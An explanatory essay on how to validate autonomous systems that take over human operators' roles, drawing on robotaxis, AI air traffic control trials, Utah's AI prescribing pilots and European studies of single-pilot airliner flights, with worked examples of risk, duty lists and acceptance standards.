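# Validating autonomous systems that replace human operators in safety-critical work

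## Operators, autonomous systems and what validation means

Validating an autonomous system means finding out whether it is fit to take over a job that a person used to do. This matters most in safety-critical work, where a mistake can injure or kill people. The operator is the person who makes the decisions in this work and has to cope when something goes wrong. Drivers, air traffic controllers, doctors prescribing medicine and technicians in a chemical plant's control room are all operators.

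An operator's job includes more than its most visible task. A taxi driver steers, but also hears a strange noise from a wheel, sees that a passenger has collapsed and pulls over for an ambulance. The operator role is all of these duties, including those that no manual lists. Task competence is the reliable performance of one specified task under specified conditions. A high test score is usually evidence only of task competence.

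*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) defines an autonomous system as one that can operate independently of human control. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers for decades, and the paper counts it among the successes. But its surroundings are simple, because physical barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls where the trains go. A car on an open road has neither protection, and its goal is also vaguer. A person told to drive from York to London decides the details on the way. When a machine drives instead, it has to make those decisions without a human's understanding of the world.

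For this reason, engineers state in advance the conditions in which a system is meant to work. This statement, the operating domain (car makers call it the operational design domain), covers places, weather, traffic, users and the state of the equipment. For a robotaxi, it might specify the streets, the top speed and the heaviest rain in which the car may carry passengers. McDermid and colleagues add that nobody can assume a system will always stay inside its domain, so its behaviour outside it also needs attention.

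### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its written specification. Validation checks that a system meeting its specification is fit for its real use.

Software that renews prescriptions could meet its specification and still be unfit for use. In a hypothetical example, the specification requires the software to renew a drug if the drug is on an approved list, the patient already has a prescription for it and no other medicine on the patient's record interacts with it. Engineers run thousands of cases, and the software follows the rules in each one, so it passes verification. Then a patient whose kidneys have been failing since the last check-up asks for more of a drug that the kidneys clear from the body. No rule mentions kidney function, so the software renews the drug, which builds up to a toxic level. The specification left out something a careful doctor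 checks, and running more cases against the same rules would not have exposed the gap.

Engineers train a machine-learning component on examples instead of writing its rules, so, as McDermid and colleagues point out, nobody has defined its objectives directly. Parts of the system may therefore have no complete specification to verify against, and engineers must rely more on validation. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report from a workshop of specialists, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe the assurance of autonomous systems as an unresolved issue and write that much current practice still mirrors the methods used for conventional computer-controlled machinery.

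### Advice, supervision and replacement

A machine can share work with an operator in three ways, and each calls for different evidence.

An advisory system makes suggestions and leaves the decision to a human. One of Farrell and colleagues' case studies is DAISY, a prototype for emergency departments developed with clinicians and patients from hospitals in York and Scarborough. It applies rules written by clinicians to a patient's vital signs, demographic details, reported symptoms and the parts of the body affected. It then proposes possible diagnoses, investigations and low-level treatments, and the clinician makes the final judgement.

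Under supervision, the system decides and a human checks the decision in time to stop it. Examples include a test car with a safety driver behind the wheel, and prescribing software where a doctor must approve each prescription before it reaches a pharmacy.

Under replacement, the system's decisions take effect with nobody in a position to stop them. People may still be involved. A company can employ staff who give remote assistance, meaning advice or decisions from elsewhere without continuous steering, and a doctor may review last week's prescriptions, though too late to prevent the first dose. For validation, replacement begins with the first decision that takes effect unchecked, even if the organisation running the system still calls the arrangement human oversight.

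If a human supervisor catches some of a system's dangerous errors, the system's safety record understates the harm to expect once it replaces the supervisor. Suppose the system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 decisions and the supervisor catches nine errors out of ten. The record will show one harmful event per 10,000 decisions. Without the supervisor, the rate rises tenfold, to one in 1,000, although the software is the same. In general, if the system errs at a rate *e* and the supervisor catches a share *c* of the errors, the recorded rate of harm is *e* × (1 − *c*), while the expected rate after replacement is *e*. Counting the supervisor's interventions helps to estimate *e*, but the count leaves out every error the supervisor missed.

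Supervisors deal with breakdowns as well as correcting decisions. McDermid and colleagues note that ordinary failures, such as a loss of communication or propulsion, become harder to manage when no human is present, and that handing control back to a person may be impracticable or even unethical.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to immediately suspend a trial in which an AI system renews prescriptions. The state refused. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the trial was already operating at the standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. That was a fair answer for a supervised system, but it will no longer apply once the physician stops approving refills in advance. The safety record from the supervised period cannot justify running the system without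 that approval.

### Robotaxis, air traffic control and prescribing

The replacement of human operators has gone furthest on the road. A taxi driver steered, watched other road users, judged where it was safe to stop and looked after the passenger and the vehicle. In the robotaxis of Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, nobody sits in the driver's seat. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service reached 14 US cities in September 2026, when it began opening to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. By mid-October, anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Using data from the California utilities regulator, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, about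 51,000 a day.

En-route air traffic controllers direct aircraft through a block of airspace between airports. They keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, plan ahead, agree handovers with neighbouring sectors and talk to pilots by radio. Trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft safe even if no further instruction follows. As of January 2026, no system in use anywhere automated these decisions, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). The tools controllers had could point out a possible conflict between two aircraft but did not suggest how to resolve it.

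Carvell and colleagues work on Project Bluebird, a British partnership between the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Their AI agents control only simulated traffic, and the team left radio communication and human factors out of the assessment. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) reports that one agent, which follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, failed all four assessed competencies in January 2025 and passed three that August. The exams were modelled on the first simulator exams that trainee controllers take, which are far from enough to earn a licence.

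AI is entering the management of real airspace. *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration launched an $875 million programme in September 2026 to make American airspace more efficient. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that Don Beyer, a local congressman, had doubts about the rollout of an AI tool at airports around Washington, and that a conversation with the agency's head eased some of them.

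Prescribing is in between. A doctor who renews a prescription confirms the medicine, asks about side effects and allergies, checks for interactions with other drugs and judges whether the treatment still works. The visit also gives the doctor a chance to offer preventive care. In a comment in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello says she fears automation will lose this duty. In Utah, the company Doctronic runs the renewal trial that the medical board wanted to stop. Its system handles 191 common drugs. In August 2026, seven months into the trial, doctors were still reviewing every case, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

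A second company, Nolla Health, went further on 5 October 2026 with a system that starts new treatments. It covers only adults with mild to moderate acne and can choose only from approved creams and other topical treatments. Patients upload photographs of their face and answer health questions, and the system recommends a treatment. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), but the state's own rules, in Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, require two physicians. After those 100 patients, the system may issue prescriptions by itself, and physicians review them later. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, expects that such trials could ultimately deliver medication with no human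 review. A licensed physician's name stays on every prescription, so a person remains legally responsible even when the system makes the decision.

### Benchmark results and validation claims

Nolla Health reports that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's treatment recommendations in real cases. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's medical adviser told reporters that it had tested more than 10,000 cases before launch. These are benchmark-type results, where a benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. A benchmark result is an average, calculated by dividing the number of successes by the number of cases.

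An average doesn't show what the failures were. Two systems can both score 96% even if one sometimes picks a milder cream than the clinician would and the other sometimes treats a skin cancer as acne. Agreement with clinicians also doesn't guarantee correctness. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's system about as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but it also means that clinicians' judgments are an inconsistent standard to measure against.

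A validation claim has a different form. It holds that the risk of the whole role, throughout a stated operating domain, is acceptable. To work out that risk, one would take every kind of situation that can arise, multiply how often it arises by the chance that the system mishandles it and by the harm that follows, and add up the results:

risk = sum over all situations of (frequency × chance of mishandling × harm)

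The sum has to include equipment faults, emergencies and situations that no test sampled. If a dangerous situation arises once in 100,000 taxi rides, a benchmark of 10,000 randomly chosen rides has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it, so a system that always fails in that situation could still score 100%. At Waymo's September volume in California, it would arise about every other day.

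No one can supply a value for every term in the sum. In practice, a validation claim rests on several kinds of evidence, which can include benchmark results. A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Who validates

The developer tests the system first because it knows the system best and can test it most cheaply, but it also has the most to gain from a good result. Doctronic's early figures came from its own physicians, who agreed with 91% of the renewals that the system recommended. They judged the system overly cautious in 31% of the cases that it declined to renew and passed to a doctor. The sample was small, according to Fierce Healthcare.

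An independent assessor repeats or challenges this work. Early in the Utah trial, Mello criticised the state for publishing little about performance and planning no independent evaluation. Utah has since begun one. By then, outside testers who deliberately attacked Doctronic's system had found potential vulnerabilities, which the state judged unlikely to harm typical users, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Assessments vary in how independent they are. NATS instructors graded the Bluebird agents against a course based on the British aviation regulator's requirements, and a separate assessor made the final judgement, but NATS is also a partner in building the agents.

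The regulator decides whether the evidence is enough to let the system operate. In Utah a company may propose its own safety benchmarks, but the AI office and the agency that licenses the profession must approve them. The office also stresses that admission to a trial is not an endorsement. A regulator may have authority over only some of the rules that apply. Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is unclear whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review. For refills, the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), which leaves much of the burden of validation with the state.

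Validation follows a rough order, whoever does it. It starts with listing everything the operator does, because an unlisted duty cannot be tested, and then setting how safe the replacement must be. Assessors examine the system much as they would a human candidate and search for failures in simulation. They check whether the simulation results carry over to real operation, and calculate how much a given amount of operation can prove. They also test what takes over when the system cannot continue, including the people it relies on. The developer then makes the whole case in writing and lets others challenge it. If the case holds up, the system enters service in stages, with continued monitoring, and what happens in service can require a return to any earlier step.

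## Listing everything the operator does

The list of an operator's duties has to draw on several sources, because any one of them may be incomplete. If a taxi company's handbook does not mention passengers who fall asleep and will not wake up, an engineer who tests a driverless taxi against the handbook will not test for them. Once the operator is gone, each duty needs a person or system responsible for it, and a test that they could fail.

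### From a job to a list

The list starts from the operating manual, the licensing syllabus and the written procedures, which formally describe the task. For example, airliners carry two pilots, and manufacturers have proposed letting one fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which is known as extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). Judging this proposal first required a list of what the two pilots do now. *Report on baseline risk framework for eMCOs* (Roelen, 2023), a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), provides that list.

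Roelen began with four broad functions from an earlier NASA analysis: coordinating the flight, controlling the aircraft's movement, managing its path and dealing with contingencies. Roelen then used scientific literature, aircraft manuals and information from airline pilots to develop 26 scenarios, such as a fuel leak, a sick passenger or closed airspace ahead. Each scenario starts with an event that requires the crew to act, branches wherever something further could change the outcome, and ends either with the flight back to normal or with some degree of harm. At each branch, Roelen lists the tasks of the flying pilot and the monitoring pilot, and the functions the aircraft must provide.

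The branches also allow a calculation. The probability of an outcome is the probability of the starting event multiplied by the probability of each branch on the way, given what has happened so far. In an invented example, a fuel leak starts on one flight in 100,000, the crew overlooks one leak in 20, and one overlooked leak in four ends in a crash:

1/100,000 × 1/20 × 1/4 = 1/8,000,000

If a pilot flying alone overlooks twice as many leaks, crashes from this cause double to one flight in 4 million. The calculation measures how much safety depends on noticing leaks, a duty that might otherwise look like sitting idle.

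Manuals describe how managers expect the work to go, and watching operators shows what the manuals leave out. For example, air traffic controllers have long used flight progress strips, slips of paper that each carry the details of one flight. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, describe an experiment that found few problems when controllers worked without strips for a short time. A qualitative study then found various longer-term uses that the experiment had not addressed. An engineer who had read only the experiment might have removed the strips without providing for those uses. Alexander and colleagues add that following a procedure takes interpretation and judgement, so even a complete manual doesn't describe everything the operator does.

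Incident reports reveal duties that come up too rarely for an observer to see. Alexander and colleagues mention a British Army officer who was killed in Afghanistan while trying to retrieve a downed drone. Recovering a stranded machine belongs on the list, although it begins after the machine's own task has ended. Reports of near misses are especially useful because they often describe a person doing something that no procedure required.

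The engineer then assigns each duty to the machine, to a person who remains (perhaps somewhere else) or to the surroundings, as when a fence keeps people off a track so that nobody has to watch for them. The list should record any duty left unassigned as a gap. Some gaps are tolerable, such as a robotaxi not loading suitcases, which will annoy many passengers, but ignoring smoke in the cabin could kill them. Someone has to judge in writing whether each gap is tolerable, or it will stay open by default.

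Reassigning duties also creates new ones. In Roelen's scenarios, the two pilots must hold a four-part briefing before one of them leaves to rest, and another when that pilot returns. A robotaxi company needs someone to decide which remote worker takes which call, a job that did not exist when every car had a driver.

### Doing the task and filling the role

Task competence covers the items on the list that come up on an ordinary day. Fitness for the role also depends on abilities that are rarely needed, which assessors can test by setting up situations that require them and watching what the system does.

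A system has to recognise when it is outside its operating domain. McDermid and colleagues want the design to cover safe entry into and exit from the domain, including when conditions change unexpectedly, as in a sudden rainstorm. If a company has approved its robotaxi for light rain only, assessors can spray a test track with more water than the limit allows and measure how long the car takes to slow down or pull over. For prescribing software, the equivalent is a patient whose answers point to a disease the software does not treat.

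To check whether the system detects faulty equipment without being prompted, assessors need to create faults deliberately. They cover a camera, let air out of a tyre or feed the system data that is several seconds old.

Operators also set priorities. A controller who sees two aircraft converging will leave a third pilot's request for a shortcut unanswered for a minute. Assessors can present the system with both demands at once, record which it handles first and check whether it returns to the other.

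A machine has to be predictable to coordinate with people. Alexander and colleagues point out that a car on an empty road could safely keep to either side, but the British Highway Code requires everyone to keep left so that traffic can flow in both directions. They think a machine can be too clever and flexible to be safe. One way to measure predictability is to stop a recording just before the machine acts, ask experienced drivers or controllers what it will do next, and count the wrong guesses.

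Communication is harder to score because a correct message can still fail to get through. Pilots repeat a controller's instructions so that errors can be caught, and a good controller notices a wrong altitude in the reply. An assessor playing the pilot can test this by repeating the wrong altitude on purpose. The Bluebird agents' exams left out the radio, so they could not include this test.

An assessor can see whether a system corrects its own errors only when new information arrives after the system has made a decision. Suppose software renews a prescription, and an hour later a laboratory result reveals kidney failure. The assessor checks whether the software cancels the prescription and alerts the patient and the pharmacy, or treats the case as closed.

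After an accident, continuing the usual task may be the worst thing to do. The engineer Phil Koopman warns in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* that a person could be trapped under the vehicle, where it has few sensors, and that the crash may have damaged its sensors and controls. Assessors can stage a collision with a dummy under the car and one sensor disconnected. The car should stay still, call for help and give rescuers a way to make it safe.

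Results like these need reporting duty by duty, because a good average could hide a system that fails every test with faulty equipment.

### Equipment faults and the missing driver

Some of the driver's duties appear in no description of driving because car engineers have built them into their safety calculations. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, rates the danger from each possible malfunction by its severity (how badly it could hurt people), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where it matters) and controllability (how readily the driver can prevent the harm). These ratings determine how rigorously engineers must develop the part, from level A to level D, the strictest. At the highest severity and exposure, the standard requires level D if drivers would struggle to control the malfunction, but only level B if nearly all of them could do so easily,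 because the manufacturer is then counting on the driver for part of the car's safety.

If a part was given a lower rating because a driver could control the car when it failed, that reason no longer holds once the driver is removed. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) calls overlooking this the implicit controllability pitfall. Its examples of what drivers do include pressing hard on the brake pedal when power assistance fails, controlling the car after a tyre bursts, and steering by starlight to a stop when the headlights go out at speed. A test of ordinary driving would include none of these. A company that fits its software to another manufacturer's car may not know what that manufacturer assumed the driver would do.

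The developer therefore has to obtain or reconstruct the assumptions, then show that the automation can do what each one requires. Where the assumptions are unavailable, Koopman, Kane and Black recommend combining at least two methods. Engineers ask how each of the vehicle's components could fail and whether the automation would react safely. They also collect defects reported in comparable production cars, because a malfunction that has already happened is credible. Known defects include brakes that respond late and a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's direction of travel. A weakness of the component analysis is that engineers still have to decide whether they can trust the vehicle itself to contain the worst malfunctions.

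Other professions have the same hidden assumption. A doctor who reads that a patient weighs 700 kilograms recognises a typing error. Software that calculates a dose from that record needs an explicit check for implausible weights, which nobody had to specify while a doctor was reading the record.

### The people who remain

Robotaxi companies still employ many people in the running of their cars. Koopman sorts the people around such machines into six roles, each of which someone can fill on site or from a distance:

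- An operator continuously controls at least one aspect of the machine, such as steering.
- A supervisor watches the machine and has to step in when necessary, even if it does not ask for help.
- A decider answers specific questions from the machine, such as whether a traffic light is red.
- A responder deals with situations that the machine cannot handle, such as a collision or a car that is stuck.
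- Standby staff wait, alert enough to take on one of the other roles in time.
- A maintainer charges, cleans, checks, calibrates and repairs the machine.

A supervisor has to notice problems, whereas a decider relies on the machine to detect them. This affects the list of duties because when a company replaces supervisors with deciders, the duty of detection passes to the machine. If the machine assigns high confidence to a wrong output, it will not refer the case to the decider.

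According to Koopman, the robotaxi industry's position is that remote assistants have no responsibility for safety. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, has written that remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions such as the dynamic driving task, which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to it. Koopman replies that a car has no reason to request help unless the answer can change what it does, in which case a wrong answer can contribute to a crash. Telling a red light from a green one is also part of the driving task. Checking the assistant's advice against the car's own sensors reduces the danger, but a car usually requests help because its sensors could not settle the matter. Koopman's argument is stronger, and anyone validating a robotaxi should test the remote assistants along with the software.

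The usual way of describing automated cars does not capture this division of labour. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) defines six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to driving wherever a human could at Level 5. At Levels 3 and 4, the system drives under defined conditions. At Level 3, a person must take over after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction. At Level 4, no human has to drive to reduce the risk, so the duty of coping with faulty equipment moves from the person to the machine.

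The SAE levels depend on who has which role in the dynamic driving task and its fallback. A role is what the design expects of someone, so a driver who ignores the road still counts as the driver. Koopman objects that services advertised as Level 4 also rely on deciders, responders and standby staff, and that the level gives almost no information about them. For example, two Level 4 services could differ in whether anyone looks under the car after a crash. Koopman's objection is more to how people use the levels than to the document that defines them, which SAE describes as "not a safety standard".

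### Ten duties of a taxi driver

The table shows who or what might take over ten of the operator's duties in a robotaxi service of the kind Koopman describes. The assignments are illustrative, and a real developer would have to name the component or job responsible for each duty.

| Taxi driver's duty | Where it went | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Steer, control speed and avoid other road users | Machine | Driving throughout the operating domain, including rare situations |
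| Interpret an unclear traffic light | Machine, with a remote decider on request | Whether the car asks when it should, and whether the answer is right and in time |
| Find a safe place for passengers to get out | Machine, or the surroundings where a city provides pick-up bays | A blocked bay, or a cyclist passing as the door opens |
| Get out of a blocked street | Remote responder, then a crew on the spot | Time until the road is clear |
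| Close a door that a passenger left open | Gig worker or road crew | How long the car obstructs traffic while it waits |
| Follow instructions from police and firefighters | Machine for gestures, remote responder for conversation | Whether an officer new to the car can get it to move |
| Help a passenger who falls ill | Remote responder, but a gap if the passenger cannot call | An actor who slumps and stays silent |
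| Look for injured people after a crash | Remote responder and emergency services, but a gap where the car has no view underneath | A dummy under the car |
| Notice a strange noise, smell or vibration | Depot staff between rides, but a gap during the ride unless sensors cover it | A loose wheel, or smoke in the cabin |
| Stop to help at someone else's accident | Nobody | Nothing to test: the company and regulator must decide whether to accept the gap |

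In a robotaxi, only the driving has passed entirely to the machine. Several of the driver's other duties are now split, with one party noticing a problem and another acting on it. A human driver who saw a passenger slump would respond within seconds. In the robotaxi, something has to detect the collapse, the call has to reach a responder, and the responder has to get help to the car. If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three work only about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Testing each step separately would show three high success rates but miss the lower combined rate.

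### One pilot instead of two

The European study of airline crews then examined what is lost when one of two operators leaves. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) applied Roelen's scenarios to flights on which one pilot rests for two to two and a half hours of the cruise. They compared the safety of these flights with that of today's flights, which have two pilots at the controls. They used earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators.

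Much of the second pilot's value comes from checking the first pilot's work. In a simulated medical emergency, a pilot alone at the controls chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The pilots corrected the mistake only after the second one returned and they reviewed the decision together. Aircraft systems could take over some predictable checks, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that replaces the rest. Pilots can check their own work, but whatever caused an error may also keep them from noticing it.

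The second pilot also watches the first for signs of illness, a duty that has no visible result on most flights. In a 1971 experiment, crew members took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice a colleague's simulated subtle incapacitation. A colleague can see sweat, closing eyes or a change in skin colour, and can ask a question. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that detects every form of incapacitation. A flight attendant who looked in every 15 minutes would find a collapsed pilot but might not notice that a pilot was confused. Cargo flights may have no attendant.

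*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) examines single-pilot operations (SiPO), in which one pilot flies alone from take-off to landing. It cites American accident data from 1980 to 1989. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases of pilot incapacitation, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely in all of them. On-demand flights such as charters had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. Charter and airline flying differ in other ways too, so the figures do not isolate the effect of a second pilot, but they do show that taking over from an incapacitated colleague is a real part of the job. Subtle incapacitation seems to be far more common. Pilots in a survey had noticed it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, although the survey did not define the term and the answers probably include tiredness.

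The second pilot also shares the workload and is available at once, whereas a sleeping pilot has to be woken and can be groggy for up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which the resting pilot has to wake up, understand what is happening and put on a mask. Fatigue also affects the pilot at the controls. In one experiment, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. Even going to the toilet is a safety problem for a pilot flying alone, because it leaves the controls unattended.

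Some results from the same experiment favoured the proposal. Pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as in normal flying. However, the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire broke out, and few crews took part.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", but they did not show that the flights would be more dangerous. Manufacturers had not given them details of the planned equipment, so the researchers could not tell how well it would fill the gaps. EASA reached the same conclusion about current cockpits. It wants new cockpit technology to be shown to be beneficial in normal two-pilot flying before anyone considers removing a pilot.

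If an airliner has only one pilot for the whole flight and that pilot collapses, the aircraft has to choose an airport, fly there and land by itself. Some aircraft can already do part of this, for instance by landing automatically after a passenger presses a button. But an airliner would need to be able to fly almost fully autonomously before the second pilot could be removed, so replacing one pilot takes most of the technology needed to replace both.

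Small jets are already allowed to fly with one pilot, under conditions such as special training and a working autopilot. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration withdrew this permission for certain Cessna Citation jets, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the previous rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). A rule that compensates for a missing crew member works only if people follow it, so the list of duties should also record who checks compliance.

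### Making the role smaller

Designers can also remove duties instead of building a machine to perform them. Driverless metros have succeeded this way. A train driver used to watch for people on the line and keep a safe distance from the train ahead. On the Docklands Light Railway, barriers and signalling perform most of these duties. Some lines, such as Line 14 of the Paris Métro, also have doors along the platform edge that open only when a train is standing there. Hardly anyone can fall onto the track, so the train does not need to recognise a falling person.

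Staff took over other duties. Docklands trains carry a member of staff who operates the doors and can drive manually if the automation fails. On lines with no staff on board, control-room staff speak to passengers over an intercom and send colleagues to a stranded train.

A machine can therefore replace an operator without having general ability, as long as it can perform the duties left to it. Narrower duties also make the assessor's job easier. A platform door, for example, must stay shut unless a train is stopped in the right place. Engineers can write a nearly complete specification for this and verify that the door meets it, which nobody can do for everything a car might meet in a street.

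The strategy works best where one organisation controls the surroundings, and a city cannot fence off all its roads. The barriers also add work, because someone must maintain the platform doors and make sure that no passenger is trapped between them and the train, a danger that an open platform does not have. A list made for one place also does not hold in another. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that presents different hazards in a factory and in a retirement home, although it is physically the same in both.

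Prescribing trials use rules to narrow the operator's role. Nolla's system may prescribe only topical acne treatments, so it never has to manage the dangers of stronger oral drugs. But the rule cannot keep out patients with other conditions, so someone or something still has to recognise when a spot in a photograph is not acne. A dermatologist does this while looking at the patient. Once the dermatologist is gone, it has to be listed as a separate task.

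## Deciding how safe the replacement must be

With a list of duties, an assessor knows what to test but not what result is good enough. Someone has to set that standard before seeing the results, because a developer who sets it afterwards can choose whichever measure the system did best on. Setting it is partly a value judgement, since other people will be exposed to the remaining danger.

### Kinds of acceptance standard

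Aviation uses an absolute failure rate. An airliner's designers must show that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from the record of earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which makes one per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures this serious and divided the rate equally among them:

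1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. This method suits equipment whose parts fail at known rates, because engineers can combine those rates. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The method works badly for machine learning. If a vision system misreads a street because the street is unlike its training examples, a second copy trained on the same examples will probably misread it too.

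A comparative standard requires the system to cause less harm than the humans it replaces, a result engineers call a positive risk balance. This standard suits driving, where police and insurers have recorded human crashes for decades. It is harder to apply to prescription renewals, because few records show how often a doctor's careless renewal hurts someone. A developer also needs data from extensive operation to show that a system meets the standard, so the standard is of limited help in deciding on a first release.

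Britain has chosen a behavioural standard, under which the system must act as a careful and competent human would. Assessors can check this before release by staging situations on a test track or in simulation. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. The government published a draft in June 2026 in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), which closed on 9 September. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final version to go to Parliament in 2027.

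The ten draft principles include obeying the Highway Code, responding to hazards before they become urgent, behaving predictably and staying within the vehicle's limits. The government decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, and collision figures arrive only after the decision to authorise it. Instead, *Automated vehicles* relies on the assumption that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. That could be wrong if the vehicles also fail in ways that no human does. As a partial check, the Act requires the transport secretary to assess the fleet's actual performance every year.

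British health and safety law adds a duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. An organisation must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. In an invented example, a company with 2,000 robotaxis could fit a camera under each one for £300, or £600,000 in all. It expects the cameras to prevent 0.2 deaths over the life of the fleet, at a cost of £3 million per death prevented. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, the cost is one and a half times the benefit, and the company should fit the cameras. At £15,000 a car, the cost would be 75 times the benefit, and the company could reasonably refuse.

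This duty suits decisions about individual safeguards, and it still applies after a system has met a numerical target. But a very dangerous system could satisfy it if every improvement were expensive, so British safety regulators combine it with an upper limit on risk.

### Turning a standard into a number

The claim "safer than a human driver" can be tested once someone has chosen the harm to count, the unit of exposure and the human comparison group, and each of these choices can change the result.

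Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) had to choose which crashes to count in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Companies that run driverless cars had reported even tiny scrapes to the federal government, whereas human drivers often do not report crashes at all. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 22% of them. Comparing all 736 with the crashes in police records would have made the driverless cars' crash rate about four and a half times as high.

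They then chose miles driven as the exposure and all human drivers in the same urban areas and years as the comparison group, leaving out motorways because the driverless cars did not use them. With these choices, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate. The sample contained no deaths, which shows a common difficulty in choosing which harm to measure. The worst outcomes matter most, but minor crashes are frequent enough to give an answer sooner. However, a system with few minor crashes could still be unusually prone to deadly ones.

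Crash rates per mile can overstate the safety benefit of a robotaxi that drives empty between rides. Suppose it crashes half as often per mile as a private car but drives 1.5 miles for every mile that a passenger travels. Per passenger mile, its crash rate is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the private car's, so the improvement is 25%, not 50%. Similarly, prescribing software that issues one-month supplies where a doctor would have issued three-month supplies makes three times as many decisions for the same patient. Its rate of harm per prescription could be lower than the doctor's even if each patient faced the same risk over a year.

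The human figures should also come from conditions similar to those the car will drive in. Waymo contrasts a motorway commute on a Tuesday morning with driving past bars at 2 a.m. on a weekend, and describes two studies that match the human figures for time and place, in an article republished in *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026). A complete standard might require the car to cause fewer than 0.5 injury crashes per million miles on city streets with limits up to 35 mph, half the rate of sober, attentive drivers on the same streets at the same hours. The figures are invented, but a car could fail this standard, and two assessors with the same data should agree on whether it had.

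### Which human counts

The average driver is a mixture of careful, careless and drunk people. Suppose that attentive, sober drivers have one crash per million miles, and that drunk or distracted drivers cover 5% of all miles and crash ten times as often. The average is then

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 crashes per million miles

A robotaxi with 1.2 crashes per million miles would be 17% better than the average driver and 20% worse than the attentive one.

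The actual risk of human driving also varies widely. Koopman (2024) reports in *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles* that 28% of US road deaths involve alcohol or other impairment. Drivers aged 60 are about 3.5 times as safe as those aged 16, and the death rate per mile is 3.4 times as high in the worst state as in the best. The average American car is also about 12 years old and may lack the automatic braking of a new one. If a new robotaxi is safer than average, automatic braking may account for part of the difference.

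A good argument for using the average anyway is that comparing robotaxis with it shows how many crashes they prevent if they replace a typical mix of human trips. If they mostly take people home from bars, they prevent even more. But someone hit by a robotaxi that ran a red light has little reason to care about the total, and a court would not excuse a human driver who did the same because drunk drivers are worse.

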